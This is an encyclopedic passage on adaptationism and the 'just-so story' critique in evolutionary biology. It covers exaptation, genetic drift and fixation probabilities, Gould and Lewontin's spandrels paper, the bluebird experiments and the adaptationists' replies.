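# Just-so stories and the critique of adaptationism in evolutionary biology

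## What an adaptation is, and what else can shape a trait

Adaptationism is a family of views in evolutionary biology that give priority to natural selection in explaining the traits of living things. Some adaptationists hold that selection is the most important cause of those traits, while others hold only that researchers should look for it first. Pluralists reply that chance, history and development often explain traits just as well as selection does. Few pluralists doubt that selection produced the eye or the wing, but they object that biologists tend to assume a trait must be good for something, think of a possible use, and accept it because it sounds right. Critics call such an explanation a just-so story.

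A trait is any feature in which organisms can differ, from the length of a leg to a stretch of DNA. Natural selection acts on a trait when individuals differ in it, their offspring tend to inherit the difference, and the difference affects how many offspring they leave. The fitness of a trait is the average number of surviving offspring its bearers leave, usually stated relative to the rest of the population. If dark moths leave 101 surviving offspring for every 100 that pale moths leave, and the young inherit their parents' colour, dark moths will tend to become more common. But chance easily outweighs a one per cent advantage while few moths have it.

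### Adaptation and current use

An adaptation is a trait that spread or persisted because natural selection favoured it for some effect it had, so calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its past. A trait's current use is what it does for its bearer now, whatever the reason it first arose. Biologists can often establish current use by watching the animal or experimenting on it.

A trait's current use can differ from the reason it evolved. The skull of a newborn mammal consists of separate plates of bone joined by soft seams, or sutures, which let the plates shift as the head passes through the birth canal. In a passage of the *Origin of Species* that Gould and Vrba (1982) quote at length in *Exaptation*, Darwin granted that sutures help with birth and may even be indispensable to it. But young birds and reptiles also have them, and they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin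 concluded that sutures arose from "the laws of growth" and that mammals took advantage of them later. Elsewhere in the book he credited the point about birds to the anatomist Richard Owen, in a sentence preserved in Darwin Online's comparison of editions. Neither man questioned that sutures are useful, but their presence in birds and reptiles undermined the obvious explanation that they evolved to ease birth. Selection may still have favoured them for another reason, such as leaving room for a growing brain.

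Biologists have not always distinguished adaptations from traits that are merely useful. As Gould and Vrba recount, George Williams argued in 1966 for using "adaptation" only where selection had built a trait for the role in question, while Walter Bock applied the word to any feature that helps its bearer survive and reproduce. The skull sutures, which help at birth, are an adaptation by Bock's definition but not by Williams's. Some biologists preferred the broad definition because they could observe a trait's present benefits but often not its origin. Gould and Vrba sided with Williams and coined "exaptation" for a useful trait that selection did not build for its present role.

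They admitted that history is harder to establish, but did not think it hopeless. They wrote that finding a small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds and covered in feathers, would settle that feathers did not begin as an adaptation for flight. Such fossils have since turned up. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly, though whether they served for warmth or for attracting mates is still speculation. A trait can appear for one reason and persist for another, so the flight feathers of modern birds are still adaptations for flight, since selection has reshaped and preserved them for the lift they give.

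### Causes other than selection for the trait itself

A single gene often affects several traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. When selection favours one of these effects, the others spread with it. Sickle-cell haemoglobin is the standard case. People who inherit one copy of the variant gene have some protection against severe malaria, and people who inherit two copies suffer from a serious anaemia. The variant persists in malarial regions because of the protection. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, calls it the first convincing example, documented in 1954, of a single gene at which carriers of two different variants do best. The anaemia itself has no benefit. It is a by-product, meaning a trait that exists as a side effect of something else and that selection never favoured.

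Body size can have a similar effect. Allometry is the regular scaling of a part with the size of the whole, and biologists usually write it as y = axᵇ, where x is the size of the body, y is the size of the part, and a and b are constants. If b is greater than 1, the part increases proportionally more than the body. Larger species of deer tend to carry antlers that are large even for their bodies. If antler weight rises with body weight to the power 1.5, a lineage that doubles its body weight will carry antlers about 2.8 times as heavy, even if selection favoured only the larger body. The size of the antlers alone is therefore poor evidence of a special use. However, a species' fit to such a curve does not prove that selection did not act on its antlers, because the exponent can itself evolve.

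Selection is also limited to the variants that arise. A developmental constraint is a limit or bias in the way an organism grows that makes some variants rare or impossible. Gould and Vrba point out that no descendant of the first feathered species is known to have evolved a coat of fur. They attribute this to cells in the embryo's skin committing early to form either hair or feathers, which closed off the other route. Constraints are hard to establish, though. Birds might lack fur simply because feathers already keep them warm. The absence of fur fits both explanations equally well, so the evidence for a constraint has to come from the embryo.

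Ancestry can also shape a trait. Darwin's example in *On the Origin of Species* is the embryo of a mammal or bird, which has slits in the neck region and arteries running in loops, like those of a fish that breathes through gills. The embryo has the slits because its distant ancestors had them, even though it does not breathe water. The surrounding tissue later forms parts of the jaw, ear and throat, but that use gives no reason to expect the layout of a fish. Biologists study such cases using a phylogeny, the branching tree of descent that relates species. If every species on a large branch shares a trait, the trait most likely arose once, in their common ancestor, and the circumstances of any one living species then do little to explain why it arose. Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins (2006), in *Adaptationism*, describe plotting trait changes on such trees as common practice.

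### Genetic drift and the odds for a new mutation

Genetic drift is change in gene frequencies through chance in a finite population. Take a colony of 50 snails in which two variants of a shell-colour gene are equally common and make no difference to survival. Snails are diploid, meaning that each carries two copies of the gene, so the colony holds 100 copies, and the next generation amounts to a random draw of 100 from the last. In the standard model of this process, which Charlesworth traces to a 1922 paper by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, the frequency p of a variant changes in one generation with a variance of p(1 − p)/(2N), where N is the number of individuals. The typical change per generation is five percentage points for the snails, but about a third of a point for a population of 10,000. Given long enough, one variant reaches a frequency of 100 per cent, which geneticists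 call fixation, and the other disappears. A naturalist who then finds only yellow snails could easily think of an advantage to being yellow, even though the colour became universal by chance.

A new mutation starts as one copy among 2N. If it is neutral, with no effect on fitness, it is as likely as any other copy to be the one from which all later copies descend. Its probability of fixation is therefore 1/(2N).

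If each copy of the mutation raises fitness by a small proportion s, the probability in a large population is about 2s. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane published this result in 1927, and the course notes in kr-colab's *Probabilities of fixation* derive it in a few lines. Call the probability of lasting success u. A copy of the gene leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, 1 + s on average, and its line dies out only if the lines of all those descendants die out. With the usual assumption about how offspring numbers vary (a Poisson distribution), this gives

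1 − u = e^(−(1+s)u).

For small u, the right-hand side is approximately 1 − (1+s)u + (1+s)²u²/2. Solving for u gives 2s/(1+s)², which is very nearly 2s when s is small. Textbooks differ in how they define s, so it is safer to remember the rule as lecture notes from the University of Utah state it, that the probability is roughly twice the advantage of an individual with one copy.

Both results are special cases of a formula that Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived for populations of any size:

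u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

N here is also the effective population size, which determines the strength of drift. In real populations it is often smaller than the headcount, but the figures below are calculated as if the two were equal.

| Effect of each copy on fitness | Chance of fixation, N = 10,000 | Chance of fixation, N = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage (s = 0.01) | 1.98% | 3.1% |
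| None (s = 0) | 0.005% | 2% |
| 1% disadvantage (s = −0.01) | effectively zero | 1.2% |

In the population of 10,000, a mutation with a one per cent advantage is about 400 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one, but it still fails about 98 times in 100. Most of these losses happen early, when the advantage makes little difference. The chance that a single copy leaves no descendants in the next generation is 36.4 per cent with the advantage and 36.8 per cent without it. Charlesworth notes that even a mutation with a ten per cent advantage, which is very large by the standards of evolution, has a roughly 80 per cent chance of being lost. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations with 200,000 runs for each value of s. The results were close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew.

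In the population of 25, selection has much less effect. The harmful mutation reaches fixation more than half as often as the neutral one, so a small population can end up with a trait that is slightly bad for its members.

These odds apply to one occurrence of a mutation. If the same favourable mutation keeps arising in the population of 10,000, about 35 occurrences give it an even chance of having succeeded at least once, so a large population may well acquire it eventually. But chance still affects which of several useful mutations establishes itself first. Charlesworth gives human resistance to malaria as an example. Different populations evolved resistance because they faced the same selection pressure, but they acquired different protective mutations, partly by chance.

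### Where "just-so story" comes from

Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902) began as bedtime stories for his daughter Josephine, who insisted on hearing them "just so", in the words she already knew. In one, elephants have trunks because a crocodile once stretched a young elephant's nose by pulling on it.

All later elephants inherit the stretched nose, which makes Kipling's biology closer to Lamarck's than to Darwin's. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that offspring inherit changes their parents acquire during life. Glenn Branch recounts the history of the phrase in *Just-So Stories*, published by the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. A scientist first used it as a criticism in 1918, when Lancelot Hogben likened Lamarck's theory to the tale of the elephant's child. In 1935 the anthropologist Earnest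 Hooton complained that anatomists had made the tarsier, a small primate that sits upright and has forward-facing eyes, the hero of a "scientific Just So story" about human descent. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould often gets the credit for inventing the insult, but he first used it in a 1977 essay. He made it famous and aimed it at adaptive explanations in particular.

A just-so story now usually means an explanation that people accept because it is plausible and fits what they already know, without a test it could fail. It may still be true. The claim that sutures evolved to ease birth was a just-so story until Owen and Darwin looked at birds. Branch questions the label as arguably disrespectful to people who are seriously trying to explain something. Critics who think evidence is missing can say so without using it.

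### The dispute before 1979

Biologists have argued over how much natural selection explains for nearly as long as the theory has existed. Darwin called selection the main but not the exclusive means of change, and Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins note that he kept changing how much weight he gave it from one edition of the *Origin* to the next. His younger associate George Romanes defended this mixed position after Darwin's death. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, and the German biologist August Weismann opposed it and gave selection a far more exclusive role.

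In the twentieth century the disagreement became mathematical. Fisher thought drift was negligible because most species number in the millions. The American geneticist Sewall Wright found an error in Fisher's calculation and showed that drift removes variation twice as fast as Fisher had said. Fisher accepted the correction but changed his view little, since even at Wright's rate a population of 10,000 needs nearly 14,000 generations to lose half its variation through drift alone. Wright put more weight on the structure of populations. He argued that selection in a single large population can get stuck at an adequate combination of traits, while a species divided into partly separate groups can reach a better one, partly by chance. Naturalists had a similar argument about snails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* cites studies from the 1950s that offered competing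 explanations of the same kinds of shell traits.

Motoo Kimura posed another challenge to explanations based on selection in 1968 with the neutral theory, which holds that mutation and drift, with little help from selection, account for most variation in DNA and proteins. The theory predicts that neutral changes should accumulate at the mutation rate whatever the size of the population. A population produces new neutral mutations in proportion to 2N, but by the fixation formula each has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation, so population size cancels out. The theory caused an immediate and lasting controversy, though many biologists who explained limbs and behaviour mainly by selection were willing to accept much of it for molecules. Over the same years, ecologists explained behaviour and the allocation of resources to offspring as the best strategies open to an animal, and that work met little resistance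 at first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin published their attack on adaptive storytelling in 1979.

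## Gould and Lewontin's case against adaptive storytelling

In 1978 the Royal Society of London held a symposium on adaptation and asked Lewontin to present the opposing view. He had vocally criticised adaptive explanations since 1975, when the biologist Edward O. Wilson published *Sociobiology*, which relied heavily on them to explain social behaviour. Lewontin disliked flying and Gould wanted to visit England, so they agreed on a joint paper that Gould would deliver. Gould recalled in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he wrote virtually all of it. His own doubts came partly from work in the early 1970s on random models of evolutionary trees, which showed him that chance could produce a lot of apparent pattern.

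In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticised the way their colleagues reasoned, using examples from architecture, anthropology and a museum label as well as from biology. They reported no new experiments. Queller (1995) called the paper "an opinion piece, a polemic, a manifesto, and a rhetorical masterpiece", and thought other biologists had already answered its arguments. The phrase "just-so story" does not appear in the paper, although such stories were its main target.

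### Spandrels and Dr Pangloss

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice stands on round arches that meet at right angles. A tapering triangular space lies between each pair of neighbouring arches. Gould and Lewontin called this space a spandrel, though architects usually call it a pendentive, and critics later disputed how little choice the builders had. Each of the four spaces contains a mosaic that fits it well. An evangelist sits in the broad upper part, and a man below him, representing one of the four biblical rivers, pours water from a pitcher into the narrow end.

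The triangles exist because the builders set a dome on arches. The mosaicists then fitted their designs to these spaces so well that a visitor might think the triangles were built for the mosaics. The triangles even influenced the dome's mosaics, which are divided into four parts to match them, although the dome is round and has no natural quarters.

Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often reverse cause and effect by treating a structure's usefulness as the reason it exists. They compared such biologists to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that everything exists for the best. Pangloss observes that noses carry spectacles and concludes that noses were made for that purpose.

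Their next example was Aztec human sacrifice. The anthropologist Michael Harner had proposed in 1977 that it arose to relieve a chronic shortage of meat, and Wilson used the proposal to illustrate an inherited human taste for meat. Gould and Lewontin replied that the Aztecs ate only the limbs, which went only to people of high rank, who already had enough food. Many experts also doubted that protein was scarce. Another anthropologist, Marshall Sahlins, had argued that sacrifice was part of a religious and political order that included social ranks and tribute from subject cities. Gould and Lewontin suspected that the Aztecs sacrificed people for reasons rooted in this order and then ate some of the bodies. They deliberately chose cases outside biology, hoping that readers would see the mistake more easily where they were not in the habit of making it.

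### From separate traits to trade-offs

The adaptationist programme, as Gould and Lewontin called it, usually proceeds in two steps. A biologist first divides the organism into traits and explains each as the best design for some function. If a trait is less than ideal, the biologist then explains the shortfall as a trade-off, meaning that improving the trait would have harmed the organism more in other ways.

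Biologists can make a mistake in dividing an organism into traits before they even consider selection. Gould and Lewontin's favourite example was the human chin, which they regarded as the product of two growth fields in the lower jaw, one for the bone that holds the teeth and one for the bone beneath. If the upper field shrinks more than the lower, a chin will stick out even if selection never favoured one. Someone who asks what the chin is for may therefore be asking about something that natural selection never acted on separately. In 1979 the example served mainly as a warning against this mistake, but biologists have since tested explanations of the chin by comparing species.

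Appeals to trade-offs can make a claim of adaptation impossible to test. Suppose a bird's bill is shorter than the best length for reaching nectar. A biologist may suggest that a longer bill would be worse for preening. This could well be true, since trade-offs are common and researchers can often measure them. But if nobody measures the disadvantage, any bill length can be taken as evidence that selection perfected either the bill or the whole bird. Voltaire's Pangloss reasons in this way when he calls his syphilis indispensable because the voyage that brought the disease to Europe also brought chocolate.

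Gould and Lewontin expected critics to call their account of adaptationism a caricature, on the grounds that all biologists admitted that drift and by-products exist, and critics soon did. They answered that biologists can admit a rival explanation in principle and still never use it. Many biologists, they said, accepted genetic drift but confined it to populations so small that they would probably die out before it mattered. They found the same complaint in George Romanes, who wrote in 1900 that Wallace never expressly ruled out causes other than selection but never recognised any either.

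### How an adaptive story survives

Gould and Lewontin listed four habits of argument. Three of them keep a biologist looking for an adaptive explanation however often the search fails.

One habit is to replace a failed adaptive explanation with another. Some clams and brachiopods (sea animals that look like clams) have shells whose halves meet in a zigzag line. Biologists first thought that the zigzag strengthened the shell, and later that it kept out large particles. They explained horns and antlers first as weapons against predators and then as signals in contests between males. Another habit is to assume that an adaptive explanation must exist even when nobody has one. The researchers Costa and Bisol expected genetic variation in deep-sea animals to be related to the stability of their environment. When they found no relation, they concluded that different groups of animals must have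 different adaptive strategies.

The last way to keep searching for an adaptive explanation is to blame ignorance of the animal's life. Wallace did this in 1899, when he argued that every detail of colour and form in land snails could be adaptive, even where the snails seemed to share one environment. He wrote that differences in plants, insects, sunshine or wind too small for people to notice might matter greatly to a snail. He could have been right, but no observation of snails could have counted against him, because he could always appeal to a difference that nobody had noticed yet.

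The fourth habit is to concentrate on what a structure does now. Boston's Museum of Science had a full-size model of *Tyrannosaurus*, and half of the information beside it was about how the animal used its tiny front legs, with the suggestion that they helped it get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin did not doubt that the animal used them for something. But its ancestors had longer arms, and a use for small arms does not explain why they shrank. They thought the reduction was probably a side effect of growth that favoured a larger head and hind legs. In 1979 this explanation was also only plausible, since they offered no measurements for it, but researchers could check its claim about proportions with the standard methods of allometry.

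These habits, and the examples that accompany them, support three separate charges:

- Biologists replace a failed adaptive story with another adaptive story, so that explanations of other kinds never get a turn.
- They accept a story because it is plausible and consistent with natural selection.
- They take a trait's current use for the reason it arose.

Relying on plausibility, inferring why a trait evolved from its current use, and considering only adaptive explanations are separate mistakes, and a biologist can make one without the others. Someone could prove by careful experiment that tyrannosaurs pushed themselves up with their arms, which would be much better evidence than plausibility, and still be wrong to conclude that the arms shrank for that purpose. Someone who tests every story strictly may still consider only adaptive ones. Gould and Lewontin said they would object much less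 to the adaptationist programme if its explanations could be tested and rejected. They said they might still find it restrictive to try adaptation first, but the alternatives would get their chance.

Some adaptive stories do fail when checked against the evidence. Gould and Lewontin repeated an anecdote from Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who studied fingerprints, about a visit from the philosopher Herbert Spencer. Galton mentioned that nobody knew the origin of the ridges on fingertips, even though anatomists had dissected the fingers of unborn children to find it. Spencer told him to start with the ridges' purpose instead, which he said was obviously to protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the openings lie along the tops of the ridges, not in the valleys between them. Spencer's explanation was as speculative as any that Gould and Lewontin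 criticised, but it implied a definite claim about anatomy, which Galton knew from observation to be false.

### The bluebird experiments

Their most detailed example was the zoologist David Barash's 1976 study of how male mountain bluebirds respond when they find another male near their mate. Barash studied two nesting pairs. While each male was away foraging, Barash placed a stuffed male near the nest, then counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the model and to the female. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice after.

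At the first showing, the males were very aggressive towards the model and less aggressive, though still substantially so, towards their mates. Aggression towards the model fell at each later showing, and aggression towards the female fell almost to zero. Barash explained this by the risk of raising another male's young. Before laying, a rival near the nest might father some of the chicks, so a male could gain by attacking him and perhaps by driving off an unfaithful mate and finding another. After laying, a newly arrived rival could not have fathered the eggs. Barash concluded that his results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

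Gould and Lewontin agreed that Barash's results were consistent with his adaptive explanation, but pointed out a simpler possibility. Each male had met the same stuffed bird three times. By the second or third meeting he might have recognised it as a fake and stopped reacting, a kind of learning called habituation. Barash could not distinguish the two explanations, because every male tested after the eggs were laid had already seen the model. The obvious control was to show it to some males for the first time after laying, which Barash had not done.

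After Gould first published this criticism in 1978, Morton and two colleagues repeated the study on eastern bluebirds, a closely related species, and added a stuffed female. They hoped to confirm Barash's conclusion but could not. No male approached his mate aggressively after inspecting the male model, at any stage of nesting. The females attacked the female model more than the males attacked the male one, and one female eventually flew off with the female model's head.

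Morton and colleagues then suggested that the difference might arise because unmated females were plentiful among mountain bluebirds and scarce among eastern ones. Threatening a mate would make sense only where a male could easily replace her. They wrote that both studies were therefore consistent with evolutionary theory, as they presumed "any careful study would" be. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory was if it could not fail in careful study.

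The second study did not show that Barash was wrong about mountain bluebirds, because it used another species and a somewhat different method. But Barash's two nests were far too few to establish how mountain bluebirds usually behave. UGA Research Magazine, published by the University of Georgia, describes later DNA work in which 19 per cent of eastern bluebird chicks were not the genetic offspring of the male at the nest. Morton and colleagues had found no aggression towards the female in this species. A male can therefore face a real risk of raising another male's young without having evolved the response that a biologist expects.

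### What the missing control could have shown

Barash's results could not support his explanation over habituation, because evidence favours one explanation over another only if it was more probable under the first. Statisticians measure the strength of the evidence by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying a person's earlier odds on the two explanations by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

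The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. They compare the paternity explanation with habituation, starting from even odds.

| Observation | Probability under paternity | Probability under habituation | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of paternity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression falls over three showings to the same males | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| Males first shown the model after laying react weakly | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
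| Males first shown the model after laying react strongly | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 18% |

In Barash's experiment, shown in the first row, the paternity explanation fits the result very well, but so does habituation, so a person who began undecided should remain undecided. Repeating the same design at a hundred nests would give stronger evidence that aggression falls, but no reason to prefer either explanation.

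The other two rows show the possible results of the control. Habituation cannot explain a weak reaction from a male who has never seen the model, so that result would favour paternity by eight to one. A strong reaction would favour habituation by four and a half to one, and the control could support paternity only because this result was also possible.

Even the favourable result would decide only between these two explanations. If males become less aggressive towards everything as the season goes on, they would also react weakly to a model they first met after laying. A researcher would need another test to check for this general decline, such as comparing their reactions to a stuffed male and a predator.

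The rescue by Morton and colleagues involves a further mistake, which the same arithmetic shows. Take the broad claim that male bluebirds treat their mates in whatever way selection favours. Suppose aggression towards the female has probability 0.9 if replacement mates are plentiful and 0.1 if they are scarce, and we treat the two cases as equally likely because nobody knows which holds. The broad claim then gives aggression a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so its absence also has probability 0.5. If a rival account with no role for selection gives the same probabilities, neither outcome is evidence for one account over the other.

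A biologist who sees the result first and then chooses the version of the theory that matches it will feel that the theory predicted the result with probability 0.9, and would have felt the same about the opposite result. But a male either threatens his mate or does not, so the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 1 and cannot both be 0.9. The theory appears to succeed because the biologist chose the version after seeing the result.

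The story about scarce mates was testable. Researchers could have counted unmated females in both species, or predicted how males would behave in a third species where they already knew the number. If eastern bluebirds had turned out to have plenty of unmated females, the story would have failed. As Gould and Lewontin tell it, Morton and colleagues offered their idea as a conjecture and concluded, without any such test, that both results fitted the theory.

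### Five kinds of alternative

Gould and Lewontin also listed alternatives to adaptationism, though they described the list as incomplete. The list is easy to misread because they often used "adaptation" for any good fit between an organism and its surroundings, whether or not selection produced it.

Gould and Lewontin listed genetic drift as an alternative that involves neither selection nor a good fit. They noted that its power to establish a harmful variant depends on N × s, the population size multiplied by the strength of selection. If two variants start out equally common, the general form of Kimura's formula gives the worse one a probability of 1/(1 + e^(2Ns)) of taking over, where s is the disadvantage of each copy. That is about 12 per cent when Ns is 1 and 45 per cent when Ns is 0.1, but only about two in a billion when Ns is 10. When many genes influence a trait such as body shape,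 selection on each gene may be weak, so some genes can become fixed for the worse variant even though selection on the trait is strong. Gould and Lewontin also warned against assuming that the right mutation will eventually spread, citing the rule that a favourable mutation succeeds with probability 2s.

A part may change because it is tied to another part that selection favours. Across vertebrate species, brain weight rises with roughly the 0.66 power of body weight. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection was responsible for this pattern because it recurs in every major group. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, the exponent is only 0.2 to 0.4. Gould had once tried to explain this lower figure as an adaptation too, but the geneticist Russell Lande used breeding experiments on mice to show that selection for body size alone produces an exponent of about 0.35. A doubling of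 body weight would then make the brain about 27 per cent heavier without any selection for a larger brain.

Selection and a better fit to the environment can each occur without the other. Lewontin imagined a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation will spread quickly, but if food limits how many young survive, the population will end up no larger than before, and may shrink if the extra young attract a predator. By the historical definition, the extra eggs are still an adaptation, since selection favoured them for their effect on reproduction. Many corals and sponges have shapes that suit the currents around them because the current influences how they grow. Genetically identical members of one colony can take different shapes in different places, so selection between genetic variants cannot explain the differences among them.

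Gould and Lewontin argued that the same adaptive problem can have several equally good solutions. The West Indian land snail *Cerion* usually has a white, thick, squat shell on windy, rocky coasts, and they accepted the conventional adaptive explanation for this. But the snails have at least two ways of growing a white shell, two of growing a thick one and three of growing a squat one, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection may explain why the snails on two islands both have such shells, while the difference in how they grow them may depend only on which changes happened to come first on each island.

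An existing part can later be put to use, as the spandrels were. If blushing evolved because it attracted mates, that would still not explain why blood is red. Gould and Lewontin's fullest biological example came from the German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, who studied a pattern of diverging lines that recurs in the shells of molluscs and brachiopods. It appears as ribs, grooves, coloured markings and structures within the mineral of the shell. In many species the coloured version cannot be a signal, because sediment or an opaque outer layer hides it. Seilacher did not know what produced the pattern. Gould and Lewontin inferred that it came from the way the shell-forming tissue grows, since simple computer simulations of growth could reproduce it. Yet one flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, has translucent triangles in this pattern on its upper side, and algae live beneath them. A biologist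 who knew only that clam could easily conclude that the pattern evolved to let in light.

### The role they left to selection

Gould and Lewontin did not deny that natural selection builds complex, useful structures. They called it the most important mechanism of evolution, as Darwin had, and said the newer explanations for horns and zigzag shells might all be right. Gould later said he knew of no way to build well-adapted structures except by selection. They appealed to Darwin partly because he had resented being misread as relying on selection alone. In the last edition of the *Origin* he complained that critics still read him this way, although he had denied it since the first.

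Gould and Lewontin also sympathized with a continental European tradition that studied an organism's basic body plan, or *Bauplan*, as a whole. Some of its leading figures believed that selection could explain a duck's webbed feet but that new body plans required an unknown internal mechanism. Gould and Lewontin rejected the idea of such a mechanism as close to mysticism. They preferred a weaker version of the argument, in which selection may drive every change but the existing body plan severely limits which changes are possible. For instance, early stages of development seem to resist change because a small error disrupts the stages that follow.

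Gould explained the difference with an image from Galton. On the strict adaptationist view, a population is like a billiard ball, which rolls wherever selection pushes it. On Galton's view, it is like a solid with flat faces. It still needs a push to move, but it can rest only on one of its faces, so its shape helps determine where it ends up.

This allowed Gould and Lewontin to call selection the most important mechanism while holding that constraints matter more in determining which paths evolution can take. The second claim is much harder to support with examples. They showed that each of their alternatives was possible and gave cases in which it seemed likely, but they did not estimate how often any of them occurs. A biologist could accept all their criticisms of method and still expect selection to explain most of the traits that naturalists ask about.

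## The adaptationists' defence

Biologists who defended adaptationism accepted some of Gould and Lewontin's criticism. Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, called their attack on unsupported adaptive explanations fully justified, though he thought the most absurd examples were several generations old. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, admitted that researchers studying social behaviour in the 1970s had proposed hypotheses much faster than they tested them. He compared the period to a gold rush, in which prospectors hurry to stake claims and have the nuggets tested later.

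Neither thought this was a reason to stop looking for adaptations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983). He wrote that adaptationist thinking has pitfalls when done carelessly, as do rival ways of thinking, but that Gould and Lewontin had found no fundamental objection to it.

### Complex organs

An eye needs a lens, a transparent front, light-sensitive cells and nerves to the brain, and chance alone is very unlikely to bring such parts together. In a hypothetical organ with 20 parts, each of which can take ten forms, setting every part at random at once would produce the single best combination about once in 10²⁰ tries.

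Natural selection can build a complex adaptation one part at a time. Suppose an adaptation has 20 parts, and each try has a one in ten chance of getting a given part right. If each correct part helps a little by itself, and selection keeps it while the others vary, finding all 20 takes an average of ten tries per part, or 200 in all. If each correct part gives only a one per cent advantage, chance will eliminate most of the helpful mutations, but about 10,000 tries would still be enough.

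The claim that selection can build a complex organ part by part assumes that every step is an improvement. If the first 19 parts of a 20-part organ were useless without the last, selection could not keep them, so biologists look for simpler versions of an organ that would still have been useful. The eyes of living molluscs, for example, range from flat patches of light-sensitive cells, through deep cups, to eyes with lenses.

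Drift is even less help where the intermediate steps are harmful, except in very small populations. Dennett (2011) used this point in an open letter to the biochemist Larry Moran to argue that even the claim that birds descended from dinosaurs, which looks like a plain historical fact, rests on an assumption about selection. Every form along the way must have been able to survive and reproduce, because drift cannot carry a lineage through a long series of seriously harmful changes.

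The argument does not require selection to be common. As Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins explain, a biologist such as Richard Dawkins can accept that selection accounts for only one per cent of genetic change, as long as that one per cent produced the organs that look designed. This kind of adaptationism is therefore compatible with the neutral theory.

A few biologists, including Stuart Kauffman and Brian Goodwin, have looked for the source of apparent design inside organisms instead of in selection. Most pluralists accept the argument for eyes and wings, as Gould and Lewontin did, but deny that it applies to the traits in dispute. A yellow shell may need only one mutation, which drift can easily establish. Even in a complex organ, some features may have no advantage. The nerve fibres of the human eye run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot.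 Selection explains why people can see, but the blind spot need not have a use.

In his letter, Dennett also counted selection against harmful mutations as part of adaptationist reasoning. One reader of the blog objected that this makes the term too broad. Some biologists explain large genomes by the weakness of selection in small populations, which lets slightly harmful extra DNA build up. Dennett's usage would make this an adaptationist explanation, even though the extra DNA has no benefit.

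### Discoveries that came from asking about function

Mayr defended adaptationism mainly by its results. He thought that every advance in physiology had come from asking what an organ is for, and one of his examples was William Harvey's discovery that blood circulates. He doubted that anyone would have discovered what the thymus or the pituitary gland does without asking that question.

Harvey's teacher, the anatomist Fabricius, published a description of the valves in the veins in 1603. He thought they slowed the blood on its way out to the limbs. Harvey realised that the valves let blood flow only towards the heart. He tied a band around a man's arm to make the veins swell, and found that he could push the blood along a vein towards the heart but not back past a valve. He also calculated that the heart pumps out far more blood in half an hour than the body could make from food in that time,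 so the same blood had to be returning. Harvey published his conclusion in 1628, and later told the chemist Robert Boyle that the valves had first given him the idea. If he had assumed that the valves were there by accident, he would have had little reason to investigate them.

But Harvey worked more than two centuries before Darwin published the theory of natural selection, and what he discovered was the current function of the valves in the veins. Pluralists object to inferring from a trait's current function why it evolved, but they have never objected to asking what that function is.

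Another of Mayr's examples better supports the search for adaptations. Fleas have bristles and spines of many shapes, and the entomologist Robert Traub found that unrelated fleas living on the same kinds of mammal or bird have often evolved similar ones. They match the host's hair so closely that he could glance at a newly discovered flea and correctly describe some features of its host. Someone who thought the bristles were accidents of growth would probably not have looked for that match.

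Queller thought that Gould and Lewontin's preferred approach, which starts from the body plan as a whole, had not set off a gold rush of its own. He cited an analysis of papers that refer to the 1979 article. Many of them mention its alternatives, explain why they do not fit the case at hand, and settle on an adaptation. This may mean that adaptation is usually the better explanation when the alternatives are tested fairly, or that biologists mention the alternatives out of politeness. Counting the papers cannot show which is true, because that depends on how seriously each one tested the alternatives. Counting discoveries is not a fair measure either, because if nearly everyone looks for adaptations, nearly everything they find will be an adaptation.

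Asking about chance has also led to discoveries. If neutral changes accumulate at a steady rate, the number of differences between the DNA of two species indicates how long ago they separated. Biologists call this the molecular clock, and they use it whatever they think about adaptation. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, pluralism has also produced new testable hypotheses in many fields, including human evolution.

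The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further answer, suggested by the philosopher Philip Kitcher's work. Researchers in a science may learn more together if they follow different strategies than if they all follow the one that looks best. If so, the success of adaptationist research is a good reason for many biologists to do it, but not for all of them to start there.

### Replacing a failed explanation

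Gould and Lewontin mocked biologists for trying another adaptive explanation when one failed. Mayr replied that every science works this way. Researchers studying how birds find their way home investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism, smell and even the effect of the earth's rotation in turn, and they were right to keep going after the first idea failed.

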